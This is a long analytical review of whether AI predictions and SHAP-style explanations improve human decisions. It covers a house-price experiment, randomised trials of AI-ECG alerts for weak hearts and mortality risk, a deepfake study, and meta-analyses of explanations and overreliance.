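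So the group that improved most was probably still less accurate than the AI and did not achieve complementary performance. Its unaided error must have been at least 22.9%, the minimum final error plus the 6.94-point reduction. Copying every AI prediction would have reduced that error by at least 8.6 points.

Beating the AI would have been difficult in any case, because the six-feature model used everything on the participant's screen and was trained on real Ames sales. Participants could add only their general knowledge of houses. An estate agent who has walked through a house might have more to add, because they know things about it that are missing from the data.

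### How certain are the differences?

The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Their widths match a calculation that treats every house as an independent observation, even when the same person priced twelve of them. But how much someone trusts the AI will tend to affect how far they move towards its estimate on all twelve houses. A group of 70 people, roughly the average size here, therefore provides less information than 840 independent guesses would.

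How much less depends on the correlation ρ between one person's error reductions on different houses. With twelve houses per person, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+11\rho}$$

| Correlation within a person | Standard error grows by a factor of | Equivalent number of independent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 840 |
| 0.05 | 1.24 | 542 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 1.79 | 263 |

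With a correlation of only 0.1, a difference would have to be 2.84 times its published standard error, instead of the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. The 421 participants also gave 5,052 prices, more than the number of houses in the dataset, so some of them must have priced the same houses. This is a second reason not to treat the observations as independent.

None of the reported tests directly checks whether highlighting worked differently for the two models. Such a test would compare the +1.06 with the −0.91, a difference of 1.97 points. This could be stronger evidence than the 1.06-point difference that the abstract emphasises, because it is 1.86 times as large and, if all the group averages are equally uncertain, only 1.41 times as uncertain. If the smaller difference were just significant, the larger one would then be comfortably so, though not if the true standard errors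 were 1.45 times the published ones. The test would also count fully only if the researchers had planned it in advance, because it is easy to find a striking pattern among six averages after seeing them.

The regression formula printed in the paper also lacks a term that combines the round (before or after the AI) with the condition (the model and display). A regression normally needs this term to test whether one group improved more than another. Without it, a simple linear regression would give every group the same improvement. A regression on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm of the error, could still give different improvements in percentage points, but they would reflect how large each group's errors were overall. For example, if the AI removed 30% of everyone's error, a group that started with 20% error would improve by 6 points and a group that started with 23% would improve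 by 6.9. That 0.9-point gap, which highlighting would not have caused, is almost as large as the one between the highlighted and plain SHAP groups.

It is unclear whether the published estimates come from exactly this formula. The analysis code could settle this, as could a table of each group's errors before and after seeing the AI.

### The estimates changed between versions

In May 2025, Guo and colleagues gave different results for the same 421 people. These are the two sets of error reductions for the six-feature model:

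| Display | May 2025 | Final version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6.50 | 5.96 | −0.54 |
| SHAP | 5.20 | 5.88 | +0.68 |
| Highlighted | 7.11 | 6.94 | −0.17 |

The highlighted explanation ranks first in both versions, but the effect of plain SHAP differs considerably between them. In the May 2025 version, people who saw a SHAP table improved by 1.30 points less than people who saw no explanation, which would suggest that the table did harm. In the final version, the difference is only 0.08 points. The advantage of highlighting over plain SHAP also fell from 1.91 points to 1.06.

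It is unclear what changed. Because the participants were the same, the cause should lie in the analysis rather than in chance differences between samples. A confidence interval does not include this kind of uncertainty, which is large here compared with the effects being estimated. The plain SHAP estimate moved by 0.68 points, while the final estimate of the benefit of highlighting is 1.06 points.

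### Did the displays differ only in the highlights?

The comparison between plain SHAP and highlighted explanations is informative only if the highlights were the main difference between them, but the screenshots suggest there were other differences.

One is the order of the features. The plain SHAP tables list them in a fixed order, with Features X and Y at the bottom. In the highlighted table for the six-feature model, Feature Y comes first, even though its effect of −$6,200 is smaller than the −$13,300 for fireplaces just below it. The highlighted table for the four-feature model is also reordered, with year of construction first and living area second. The order may follow each feature's contribution to the complementary information, which would be a sensible design. But people tend to pay more attention to the top of a list, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlights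 from that of the order.

The SHAP values themselves are also puzzling. Subtracting them from the predictions in the screenshots gives four different base values:

| Model | Display | Prediction | Sum of SHAP values | Implied base value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature | SHAP | $286,100 | +$56,700 | $229,400 |
| Six-feature | Highlighted | $134,900 | −$22,300 | $157,200 |
| Four-feature | SHAP | $238,700 | +$26,800 | $211,900 |
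| Four-feature | Highlighted | $122,000 | −$21,600 | $143,600 |

Two models can have different base values, but each model should have only one. The six-feature model has two that differ by $72,200, and the four-feature model has two that differ by $68,300. Rounding cannot explain gaps this large. Noise could, if Guo and colleagues added it to the predictions after calculating the SHAP values, but noise in only one model's predictions would not explain both gaps.

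In both models, the plain SHAP screenshot has the higher base value. If the two displays really used different base values, participants in different groups would have seen different explanations of the same prediction. For a $200,000 prediction from the six-feature model, the effects would add up to −$29,400 in the plain SHAP display and +$42,800 in the other. Participants could not have noticed this, because they never saw the base value. However, the plain SHAP screenshots also show the more expensive houses. With only one screenshot for each combination of model and display, we cannot tell whether the difference comes from the display or the house. It could also be a mistake in the screenshots that did not affect the experiment.

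### A difference that the researchers created

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they built the complementarity into the experiment. The year of remodelling and the quality of materials are ordinary facts about a house that most people could have used if they had seen the labels. With the labels hidden, people's guesses lacked this information and the six-feature model could supply it. This is a reasonable way to create two equally accurate models with different ACIVs, but an experiment designed this way cannot show how often a model in ordinary use has this kind of advantage, or how people respond when a feature is unreadable because nobody knows what it means.

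## Do predictions from signals people cannot read help outside that experiment?

Some medical models use patterns that never had names, so nobody had to disguise them. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as traces. Doctors read these traces for rhythm problems and heart attacks, but have had limited success using them to find hearts that pump weakly. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can find these hearts from subtle patterns in the traces, which people find hard to notice. In several randomised trials, doctors received such predictions as plain alerts.

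### Alerts that a scan can confirm

The best-known trial, EAGLE, tested a model that predicts low ejection fraction. Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and the trial counted 50% or less as low. The condition is treatable but often causes no symptoms. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, shows whether a patient has it.

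*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams to receive the model's results or to work as usual. All 22,641 patients had an ECG during routine care. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients whose teams had the results and in 1.6% of the others.

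The clinicians got very little information from the report shown in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019). It gave a positive or negative result and, if positive, suggested an echocardiogram. It also included a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. A positive result triggered an email, and clinicians who took no action got weekly reminders, according to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*.

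*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital whose doctors were not heart specialists. In the alert group, an on-screen alert flagged high-risk patients to their doctors. Within 30 days, doctors found new cases of low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% of those in the control group.

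In both trials, the model also ran silently on the control patients, so we can compare the patients it flagged in both groups. The EAGLE patient counts come from *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). We calculated the number of EAGLE diagnoses from the published percentages, and in the last row we assume that every diagnosis came from a scan.

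| Flagged patients | EAGLE, alert | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, alert | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 692 | 664 | 629 | 583 |
| Had a scan | 343 (50%) | 253 (38%) | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| New diagnoses | about 135 | about 96 | 79 | 50 |
| Diagnoses per 100 scans | 39 | 38 | 34 | 20 |

In EAGLE, the alerts led doctors to scan more of the flagged patients, and each scan was about as likely to find a weak heart as before. In Taiwan, doctors scanned no more flagged patients than usual, and possibly fewer, but they were better at choosing which ones to scan.

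It is unclear how they did so. Every flagged patient had the same alert, so doctors could not use it to choose which of them to scan. Tsai and colleagues point to heart specialists, whom doctors consulted for 29.3% of flagged patients in the alert group and 23.5% in the control group. But specialists cannot be the whole explanation, because among flagged patients who never saw one, doctors in the alert group still found more cases (43 against 33) with fewer scans (135 against 180). Both comparisons rely on an analysis of consultations that Tsai and colleagues did only after seeing the results. They also suggest that the alert may have made doctors examine patients more carefully.

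The extra cases found with the alert were milder ones. Among flagged patients in Taiwan, doctors found 15 severe cases (an ejection fraction of 30% or less) with the alert and 17 without it, compared with 64 and 33 milder cases. Doctors may already notice most severe cases without help. If so, the model helped with the cases where they had the least evidence for their own judgement.

Tsai and colleagues originally registered a much larger version of the Taiwanese trial, with 84,000 patients, a cutoff of 35% and 90 days of follow-up. They updated the registration in October 2024, well over a year after the last patients entered the study. They disclose the changes and give clinical reasons for them, but changing the outcome so late makes the positive finding less convincing.

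Ahmed and colleagues pooled these two trials with a third and found 36% more new diagnoses with the AI, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients screened. The third trial, of pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, is weak evidence on whether doctors act on a prediction, because every woman in its AI group had an echocardiogram at the start whatever the model predicted. That alone would tend to uncover more cases. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the main result as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating seems more reasonable, since the doctors knew which patients had alerts and the trials differed in what they measured.

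More diagnoses do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of patients diagnosed in the earlier trial received at least one prescription, so the diagnoses did lead to treatment. But deaths within 30 days in the Taiwanese trial were nearly the same in both groups (4.3% and 4.5%), and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. Further trials are under way, including HEART-AI, which uses a modified version of EchoNext. Its researchers expect it to double the diagnosis rate for structural heart disease at 90 days, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

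### What the scan contributes

In validation data, the Taiwanese model flagged 72.4% of patients with a low ejection fraction and correctly cleared 89.1% of the others. If 300 of 10,000 patients had the condition, the model would flag 217 of them, along with 1,057 patients who did not have it, so only 17% of its alerts would be right. Doctors who prescribed heart drugs on the alert alone would treat about five people unnecessarily for each one who needed treatment. If they first scanned everyone with an alert, they would find the same 217 patients and rule out the other 1,057 with 1,274 scans, compared with 10,000 to scan every patient.

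This doctor does not have to understand the trace or decide whether a particular alert is correct. The only decision is whether to order a scan. If *p* is the chance that a flagged patient has the condition, *B* the benefit of finding it and *C* the cost of scanning, the scan is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C}{B}$$

If finding a case is worth 20 times the cost of a scan, a 5% chance of finding one is enough to justify the scan. A model's alerts can therefore be worth following even if most of them are wrong.

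The scan also limits the harm when people use the prediction poorly. In the house-price experiment, people who only partly trusted the AI kept some of their own error in their final answer. But a doctor who only partly trusts an alert and still orders the scan gets the same answer as one who trusts it completely.

The model can also miss someone, and then no alert prompts a scan that could correct the mistake. In the example, 83 patients with weak hearts would get no alert, and a doctor might take that as reassurance. There was no sign of such false reassurance in Taiwan. Among patients the model classified as low risk, doctors found 25 cases in the alert group and 21 in the control group, with almost the same number of scans.

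### An alert with no single test behind it

In a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave doctors warnings that a patient was at high risk of dying, which no scan can confirm (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). The message included a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", and doctors could click through to the ECG and the model's result, according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*.

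Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, is 0.70 to 0.99, and its upper end is just below 1, the value that would mean no effect. The reduction was mainly among flagged patients, and those in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group.

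Lin and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how the alerts reduced deaths. Among patients who scored above the alert threshold, 0.2% died of heart problems with the alert and 2.4% without it. Only about a tenth of patients scored that high, so these rates represent about 2 deaths and about 19. Such a large effect from so few deaths may well shrink in a repeat trial. Several of the researchers could also profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

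Some of the benefit may have had little to do with unreadable patterns. Of the patient characteristics that Lin and colleagues compared with the model's risk score, age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score correlated with it most strongly, and a doctor can read all three from the chart. The message may have worked partly by making a busy doctor look again at someone who was visibly ill.

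Alerts can help in this way even when doctors already know the pattern. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a 43,234-patient trial of an AI that detects a type of heart attack doctors already diagnose from the ECG. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the artery was 82 minutes with the AI and 96 minutes without it. To find out how much an unreadable signal adds, researchers would have to compare an AI alert with a simpler prompt, such as one based on age and heart rate. The control groups in EAGLE and the two Taiwanese trials received usual care without any prompt.

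### A device that doctors seldom used

TRICORDER, a British trial, tested a stethoscope whose software checks the heart for weak pumping, irregular rhythm and faulty valves. Doctors can already detect some of these problems without the software. StatsChat (2026) notes that the most important abnormal rhythm is very obvious from the pulse. Researchers assigned 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients to receive the devices and training, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to routine care (Hinze, *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*).

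The practices with the stethoscope did not detect more heart failure than the other practices. Their detection rate was 0.94 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes this to doctors using the device inconsistently. The doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with it, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. Even if those examinations had found many extra cases, the effect on the overall rate could have been too small to see.

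Press reports emphasise that doctors found more disease when they used the stethoscope as intended, but this comparison is much weaker than the randomised one. Under the trial's protocol, clinicians could choose when to use the device, and they would naturally use it when they already suspected a heart problem. We would expect more disease among those patients even if the software added nothing.

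Part of the difference from EAGLE is how the prediction arrived. EAGLE's model ran automatically on ECGs that patients were having anyway, and the result came by email. In TRICORDER, a doctor had to use the device to get a prediction.

### How much of a prediction people absorb

Someone deciding whether a video is a deepfake usually has no equivalent of an echocardiogram. They can watch the video again, but that is the same evidence that left them unsure. This makes the deepfake study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed a useful contrast. There, the AI raised people's judgements only from about 15% to about 30% of the available information value, when its predictions contained about 65%. (The model's accuracy on new videos was also about 65%, but this is a coincidence.)

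People therefore closed only 15 points of the 50-point gap between their own judgements and the model's. Information from the model is lost when the same prediction leads to different answers, for example because viewers mix it with their own unreliable impressions, or because some trust it and others don't. Caution alone would not cause this loss. Suppose the model gives either a 90% or a 10% chance that a video is fake, and a cautious viewer always answers 70% in the first case and 30% in the second. These answers are less extreme, but an ideal decision-maker could still work out from them exactly what the model predicted.

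We can calculate what the figures would mean in one simple case. Imagine that a share *q* of the final answers copy the model exactly and the rest repeat the viewer's first judgement. If the ideal decision-maker knew which answers were copies, the information value would be

$$65q+15(1-q)=30$$

which gives *q* = 0.3. Without that knowledge, more than 30% of the answers would have to be copies to reach the same value. The real viewers need not have behaved like this. The same 30% could also come from a population in which everyone followed the model a little, and inconsistently.

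Guo and colleagues also tested seven visible properties of the videos. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgements than to the model's predictions, which suggests that viewers missed or underused this visible cue. Knowing whether a video showed a person with dark skin would have added more to the model's predictions, so people seem to have used that information more than the model did. Viewers and the model apparently relied on partly different evidence, and combining their judgements well could have exceeded the model's 65%.

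This case is therefore a less clear example of a prediction from signals people cannot read than the ECG trials are. A viewer cannot see how the model reaches its estimate but can see some of the relevant evidence on the screen. Doctors in EAGLE also left much of the prediction unused, ordering a scan for only half of the flagged patients, but we cannot compare that figure directly with the 30% because the two measure different things.

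### Test, track record and false alarms

Three conditions could explain why predictions were more useful in the ECG trials than in deepfake detection: doctors had a test that could confirm the prediction, they may have known more about how reliable the model was, and a false alarm may have had only minor consequences. The test keeps a wrong prediction from leading to a wrong treatment. In the rule for ordering a scan, the model's track record helps the doctor estimate *p*, and the consequences of a false alarm are part of *C*.

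In EAGLE and the Taiwanese scan trial, the test is hard to separate from the harm of a false alarm because the test limits that harm. Without echocardiograms, a false alarm could lead to years of unnecessary medication.

A confirming test does not seem strictly necessary. No single test could confirm the mortality alert, though doctors could examine the patient and order several tests. People in the house-price experiment improved by about 6 points when they saw only the predictions of either model. Access to a test is not enough either, since doctors in TRICORDER could refer patients for a scan and the trial still found no benefit.

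Low stakes are not enough to make people use everything a model offers either. A wrong answer about a video in an online study does little harm to the viewer, yet viewers used only part of what the model offered. People do consider the stakes when they are real. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians from EAGLE, and one described having to tell a patient that the scan was normal but had cost several thousand dollars. Thao and colleagues assume a price of $1,801 per scan. Across all patients in EAGLE, the alert group had about two extra scans for each extra diagnosis, or roughly $3,600 at that price, although the difference in scans could be due to chance. Clinicians also mentioned burdens other than money, such as a half-hour phone call to a patient who was not expecting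 one.

These trials provide the least evidence about the track record, because none of them varied what doctors knew about the model's past performance. Clinicians told Barry and colleagues that they wanted data showing the tool improved patients' health. Some judged it by the few alerts they had received, and one began "almost disregarding" the alerts after the first couple concerned patients with known heart disease.

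Clinicians in EAGLE saw too few flagged patients to judge the model reliably from their own experience. The 181 clinicians in the alert group each had fewer than four flagged patients on average and ordered about two scans. If 39% of scans find a weak heart, a clinician who orders two has a 37% chance that neither finds one, and may conclude that the model doesn't work.

Clinicians responded very differently to the tool. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that those who followed its recommendations most often were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed them least. According to Cardiovascular Business, clinicians counted as high adopters if they ordered a scan at least 64.3% of the time the tool recommended one. Much of the gap may exist simply because doctors who scan more flagged patients find more cases.

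Barry and colleagues interviewed the five teams that had followed the alerts most and the five that had followed them least, and found no prominent differences in what they said. Interviewees mentioned the lack of an explanation mainly because it made talking to patients difficult. One clinician was uneasy about calling someone to say they might have heart failure "because a computer said so".

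## What do SHAP-style explanations do to human error in other studies?

The doctors in the ECG trials acted on alerts that did not list the features behind them. In other experiments, researchers gave people such a list, or highlighted the parts of a text or image that mattered most to the model, and measured how often people decided correctly. Most of these experiments used features that people could interpret, such as the words of a review or a person's age and occupation.

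### Persuasion can look like help

Explanations can affect both overreliance and its opposite, under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that people accept and *w* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The team's accuracy is then

$$a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

A useful explanation would raise *r* or lower *w*. But suppose an explanation only makes the AI more convincing, so that *r* and *w* both rise by the same amount Δ. The team's accuracy changes by

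$$(2a-1)\,\Delta$$

which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, a 10-point rise in acceptance adds 7.4 points of accuracy, even if people have learned nothing about which advice to trust.

Bansal and colleagues found this problem in the studies that had made explanations look effective. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, for example, they were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with AI advice and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a house-price study, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people shown a model's predictions and most important features, and $200,000 for the model alone. The model's help closed about three quarters of the gap, but people would have done better by copying every prediction. These comparisons also don't separate the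 effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. It was right on 84% of 50 beer reviews, 84% of 50 book reviews and 65% of 20 law-school admission questions, while unassisted people in pilot studies scored 87%, 85% and 67%. The comparison group, about 100 people per task, saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words chosen with LIME. Like SHAP, LIME gives each feature a weight, but it gets the weights from a simple approximation of the model around the case being explained. For the admission questions, the explanation was a short argument written by an expert. Participants who rated reviews earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

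People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI working alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI. Those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a rise of one percentage point in acceptance of right advice offsets a rise of 5.25 points in acceptance of wrong advice. If the true net effect was zero, acceptance of wrong advice must have risen about five times as much as acceptance of right advice. That is plausible because people already accepted most of the right advice, which left little room for an increase.

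On book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes easy to spot. Participants saw the right answer after every review, so they may have learned to discount the AI despite its explanations. They also reported ignoring it more often on this task than on the others.

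Better explanations did not raise accuracy either. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both answers, either always or only when the AI was unsure, and replacing the LIME highlights with phrases an expert had picked. Showing both sides when the AI was unsure made people agree with it less often in those cases. But someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer alone, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

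### Feature weights or similar cases

Other explanations give people examples instead of weights. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used both kinds. Half used a census profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half read a biography and chose the person's profession from five options. All the features were readable, and participants could see all the information the AI had about each case.

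Participants first judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with the AI. For eight cases, they saw LIME weights. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right on ten cases and wrong on six. The counts that Chen and colleagues published give these error rates:

| Task and explanation | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI |
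|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, feature weights | 64% | 82% | 26% | 14% |
| Income, similar cases | 54% | 62% | 28% | 9% |
| Profession, feature weights | 56% | 77% | 28% | 11% |
| Profession, similar cases | 49% | 51% | 37% | 15% |

The income question has only two answers, so a participant who was wrong when the AI was wrong had accepted its advice. For professions, 77% is an upper limit on acceptance, because a participant could reject the AI's answer and choose a different wrong one. Participants rejected right advice less often when they saw either feature weights or similar cases. But when the AI was wrong, they also made more errors. The error rate rose by about 20 points with feature weights, and by 8 points in one task and 3 in the other with similar cases.

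But no group saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so people may have followed wrong advice simply because they had advice, and LIME may have added nothing. The comparison between the two displays is fairer, but it rests on 13 people per task, who each saw three wrong predictions with each display. Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Most of their participants also used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts in them.

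Chen and colleagues deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. On new cases, the income model is right 80.8% of the time and the profession model 75.4%, but participants met an AI that was right 62.5% of the time. We can estimate what would have happened at the usual accuracy by assuming that people would respond to right and wrong advice just as they did in the experiment:

| | Person alone | With feature weights | With similar cases | AI alone |
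|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, as tested | 61% | 61% | 71% | 62.5% |
| Income, usual AI accuracy | 67% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| Profession, as tested | 60% | 64% | 71% | 62.5% |
| Profession, usual AI accuracy | 63% | 73% | 76% | 75% |

At the usual accuracy, people shown feature weights do better than people alone on both tasks, but still worse than the AI. People shown similar cases do about as well as the AI, so their apparent complementary performance nearly disappears. They still do better than people shown feature weights.

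Similar cases may have helped because they contain information that feature weights lack. In 23 of the 78 judgements where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong on both similar cases, and participants got 20 of these right. They got only 14 of the other 55 right. When the AI was right, it had never been wrong on both similar cases, so two past mistakes were a strong warning. The true answers shown with those mistakes probably often pointed to the correct answer. LIME weights and SHAP values include neither past mistakes nor true answers.

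Even so, participants compared the cases rather than simply copying them, discounted those that seemed too different, and sometimes noticed something new in the text. Copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions. Other experiments have had the opposite result. Chen and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations were worse than feature-based ones at producing appropriate reliance. They also point out that researchers have tested quite different kinds of examples.

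The recordings also give some idea of how people might react to a feature they cannot interpret. Participants who could not make sense of an explanation tended to defer to the AI. When shown feature weights, participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in eight income judgements, and in five of these they said they had only a weak intuition about the case. They made ten similar mistakes about professions. In four of these, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. Participants also sometimes rejected right advice because they disagreed with the weight given to a feature they could read. Someone who cannot read a feature has no basis for that objection, so hiding its meaning could reduce under-reliance and increase overreliance.

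### What happens on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of experiments that compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In a partly different set of experiments, advice with an explanation raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no advice. Most of that improvement therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

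An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is hard to notice in practice. In the beer-review experiment, the scores of people shown the AI's confidence had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so an effect of this size would be less than half a point, or about one extra correct answer for every 220 reviews.

Feature explanations did slightly better than that average, with an effect of 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.19). The effect was 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the case would have changed the prediction. These differences were not statistically significant, so Haag's results do not support a general preference for examples over feature explanations. They do somewhat support the claim that feature explanations can reduce error.

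The effect was larger in studies at higher risk of bias. It was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. Some results fit that view, such as an investment task in which explanations changed how people weighed different information and sometimes led to worse decisions. But when Haag removed 5 unusual comparisons out of 68, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Most of the remaining comparisons show a similarly small effect. Haag measures overall accuracy, though, so an average near zero could still hide the kind of trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found.

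Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers, which excludes estimating house prices. But the tiny effect of plain SHAP in Guo and colleagues' experiment is close to what we would expect from these results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a similar conclusion about explanations in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, the meta-analysis that found no human-AI synergy on average. They compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and found no significant difference in how much teams improved on the person alone, or on the better of the person and the AI. They suggest that researchers may wish to spend less effort on explanations and more on how people and AI divide a task. These comparisons are weaker because the two groups of experiments may also have differed in their tasks, participants or models, which could hide a real effect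 or create a false one.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and checked whether participants had learned the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback. The table shows how teams with explained advice compared with the better of the person and the AI, in standard deviations:

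| Explained advice | Number of results | Team minus the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because someone who sees which features led to a prediction, and then learns whether the prediction was right, can find out where the AI tends to go wrong. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference to synergy.

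The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment. Comparisons between studies can mislead. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants got feedback after every review, and human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations as with them. Someone who looked only at the teams with explanations could wrongly credit their success to combining explanations with feedback.

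Berger and colleagues expect people to learn less from feedback when useful features are missing or opaque. In three studies, participants saw the result of every trial, but they learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals.

### Clinicians with explained predictions

People who know a task well might be better at judging an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate a fetus's age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate and 65 with an estimate and an explanation. The explanations were heatmaps and parts of earlier images that resembled the new one, so they were closer to Chen and colleagues' similar cases than to SHAP.

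The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they used its estimate when it was better than their own and did not use it when it was worse. They did so 65.8% of the time with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, again not a significant change. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance, the opposite of the usual worry about explanations. But the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so they had more opportunities to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

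The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, which the averages do not show. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate, and some of the others became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit.

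With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nicolson and colleagues also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a small but consistent improvement harder to detect. But the explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

The sonographers were used to such images, but they normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and here they had to judge its age by eye. The model had no extra input but got much more information from the same images. A heatmap can show where some of that information is without showing a clinician how to interpret it. The experiment is therefore closer to the case of features people cannot interpret than a task with reviews or census profiles is.

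Nicolson and colleagues cite two other clinical studies with mixed results. In one, explanations could help non-specialists review X-rays but did not significantly improve specialists' performance. This is evidence that explanations can reduce error among people who know less about the task. In the other, explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices of antidepressants worse, which is another case of overreliance.

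*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared feature contributions with other information about an AI. Participants agreed with the AI's advice 63% of the time when they saw feature contributions, 76% when they saw examples and about 69% when they saw how well the model performed. They agreed with the Centor score, a standard clinical rule for the same diagnosis, only 42% of the time. The title reports better accuracy, but any gain over the Centor score could come from a better model, because both the prediction and the information shown with it differ. We also can't tell from agreement alone whether people accepted more right advice, more wrong advice or both.

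Chen and colleagues cite child welfare research in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior caseworkers did more screening of their own. The difference is again in how much people relied on the algorithm, not in how accurate their decisions were.

Much of the clinical work on SHAP measures opinions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians strongly supported SHAP, and many felt that it agreed with their experience. One said that the most important feature "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". A clinician who could have guessed the explanation has probably learned little from it, though the agreement may be reassuring. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations favourably, but the researchers say these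 ratings should not count as evidence of clinical benefit. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, by contrast, adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

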